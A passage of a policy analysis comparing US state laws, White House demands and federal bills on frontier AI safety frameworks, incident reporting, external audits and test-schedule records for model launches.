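| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| White House demands on labs | Process still in development | Immediate incident disclosure, external safety auditors |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government test results, safety frameworks, incident reports |
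| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Independent verification and a decision on each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised since July | Independent evaluations |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in June | Reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three state laws. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and has since given them until December 31 to hire external auditors. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes the June bill, which would require developers to send the reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

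Incident reports are the most common element, but on their own they would have the same main weakness as the enforcement cases, which cover only failures. Reports of near misses would help. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act had four triggers for a report within 72 hours, three of which didn't require harm.

Government evaluators inside a lab could record test dates themselves, and would notice if managers asked them to finish early. Waivers are the larger gap. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, but don't mention waivers. Neither do Hashim and colleagues in their comparison of the three bills. An external auditor could still ask for waivers, since a launch decision should leave some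 written record.

California may be able to act sooner. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the state's law, says officials still have to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. Officials could encourage labs to name each planned test, give its normal length and explain any departure from it. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws.

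Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. Labs could keep records of their test schedules and launch approvals now, which would give researchers a baseline from before the law.
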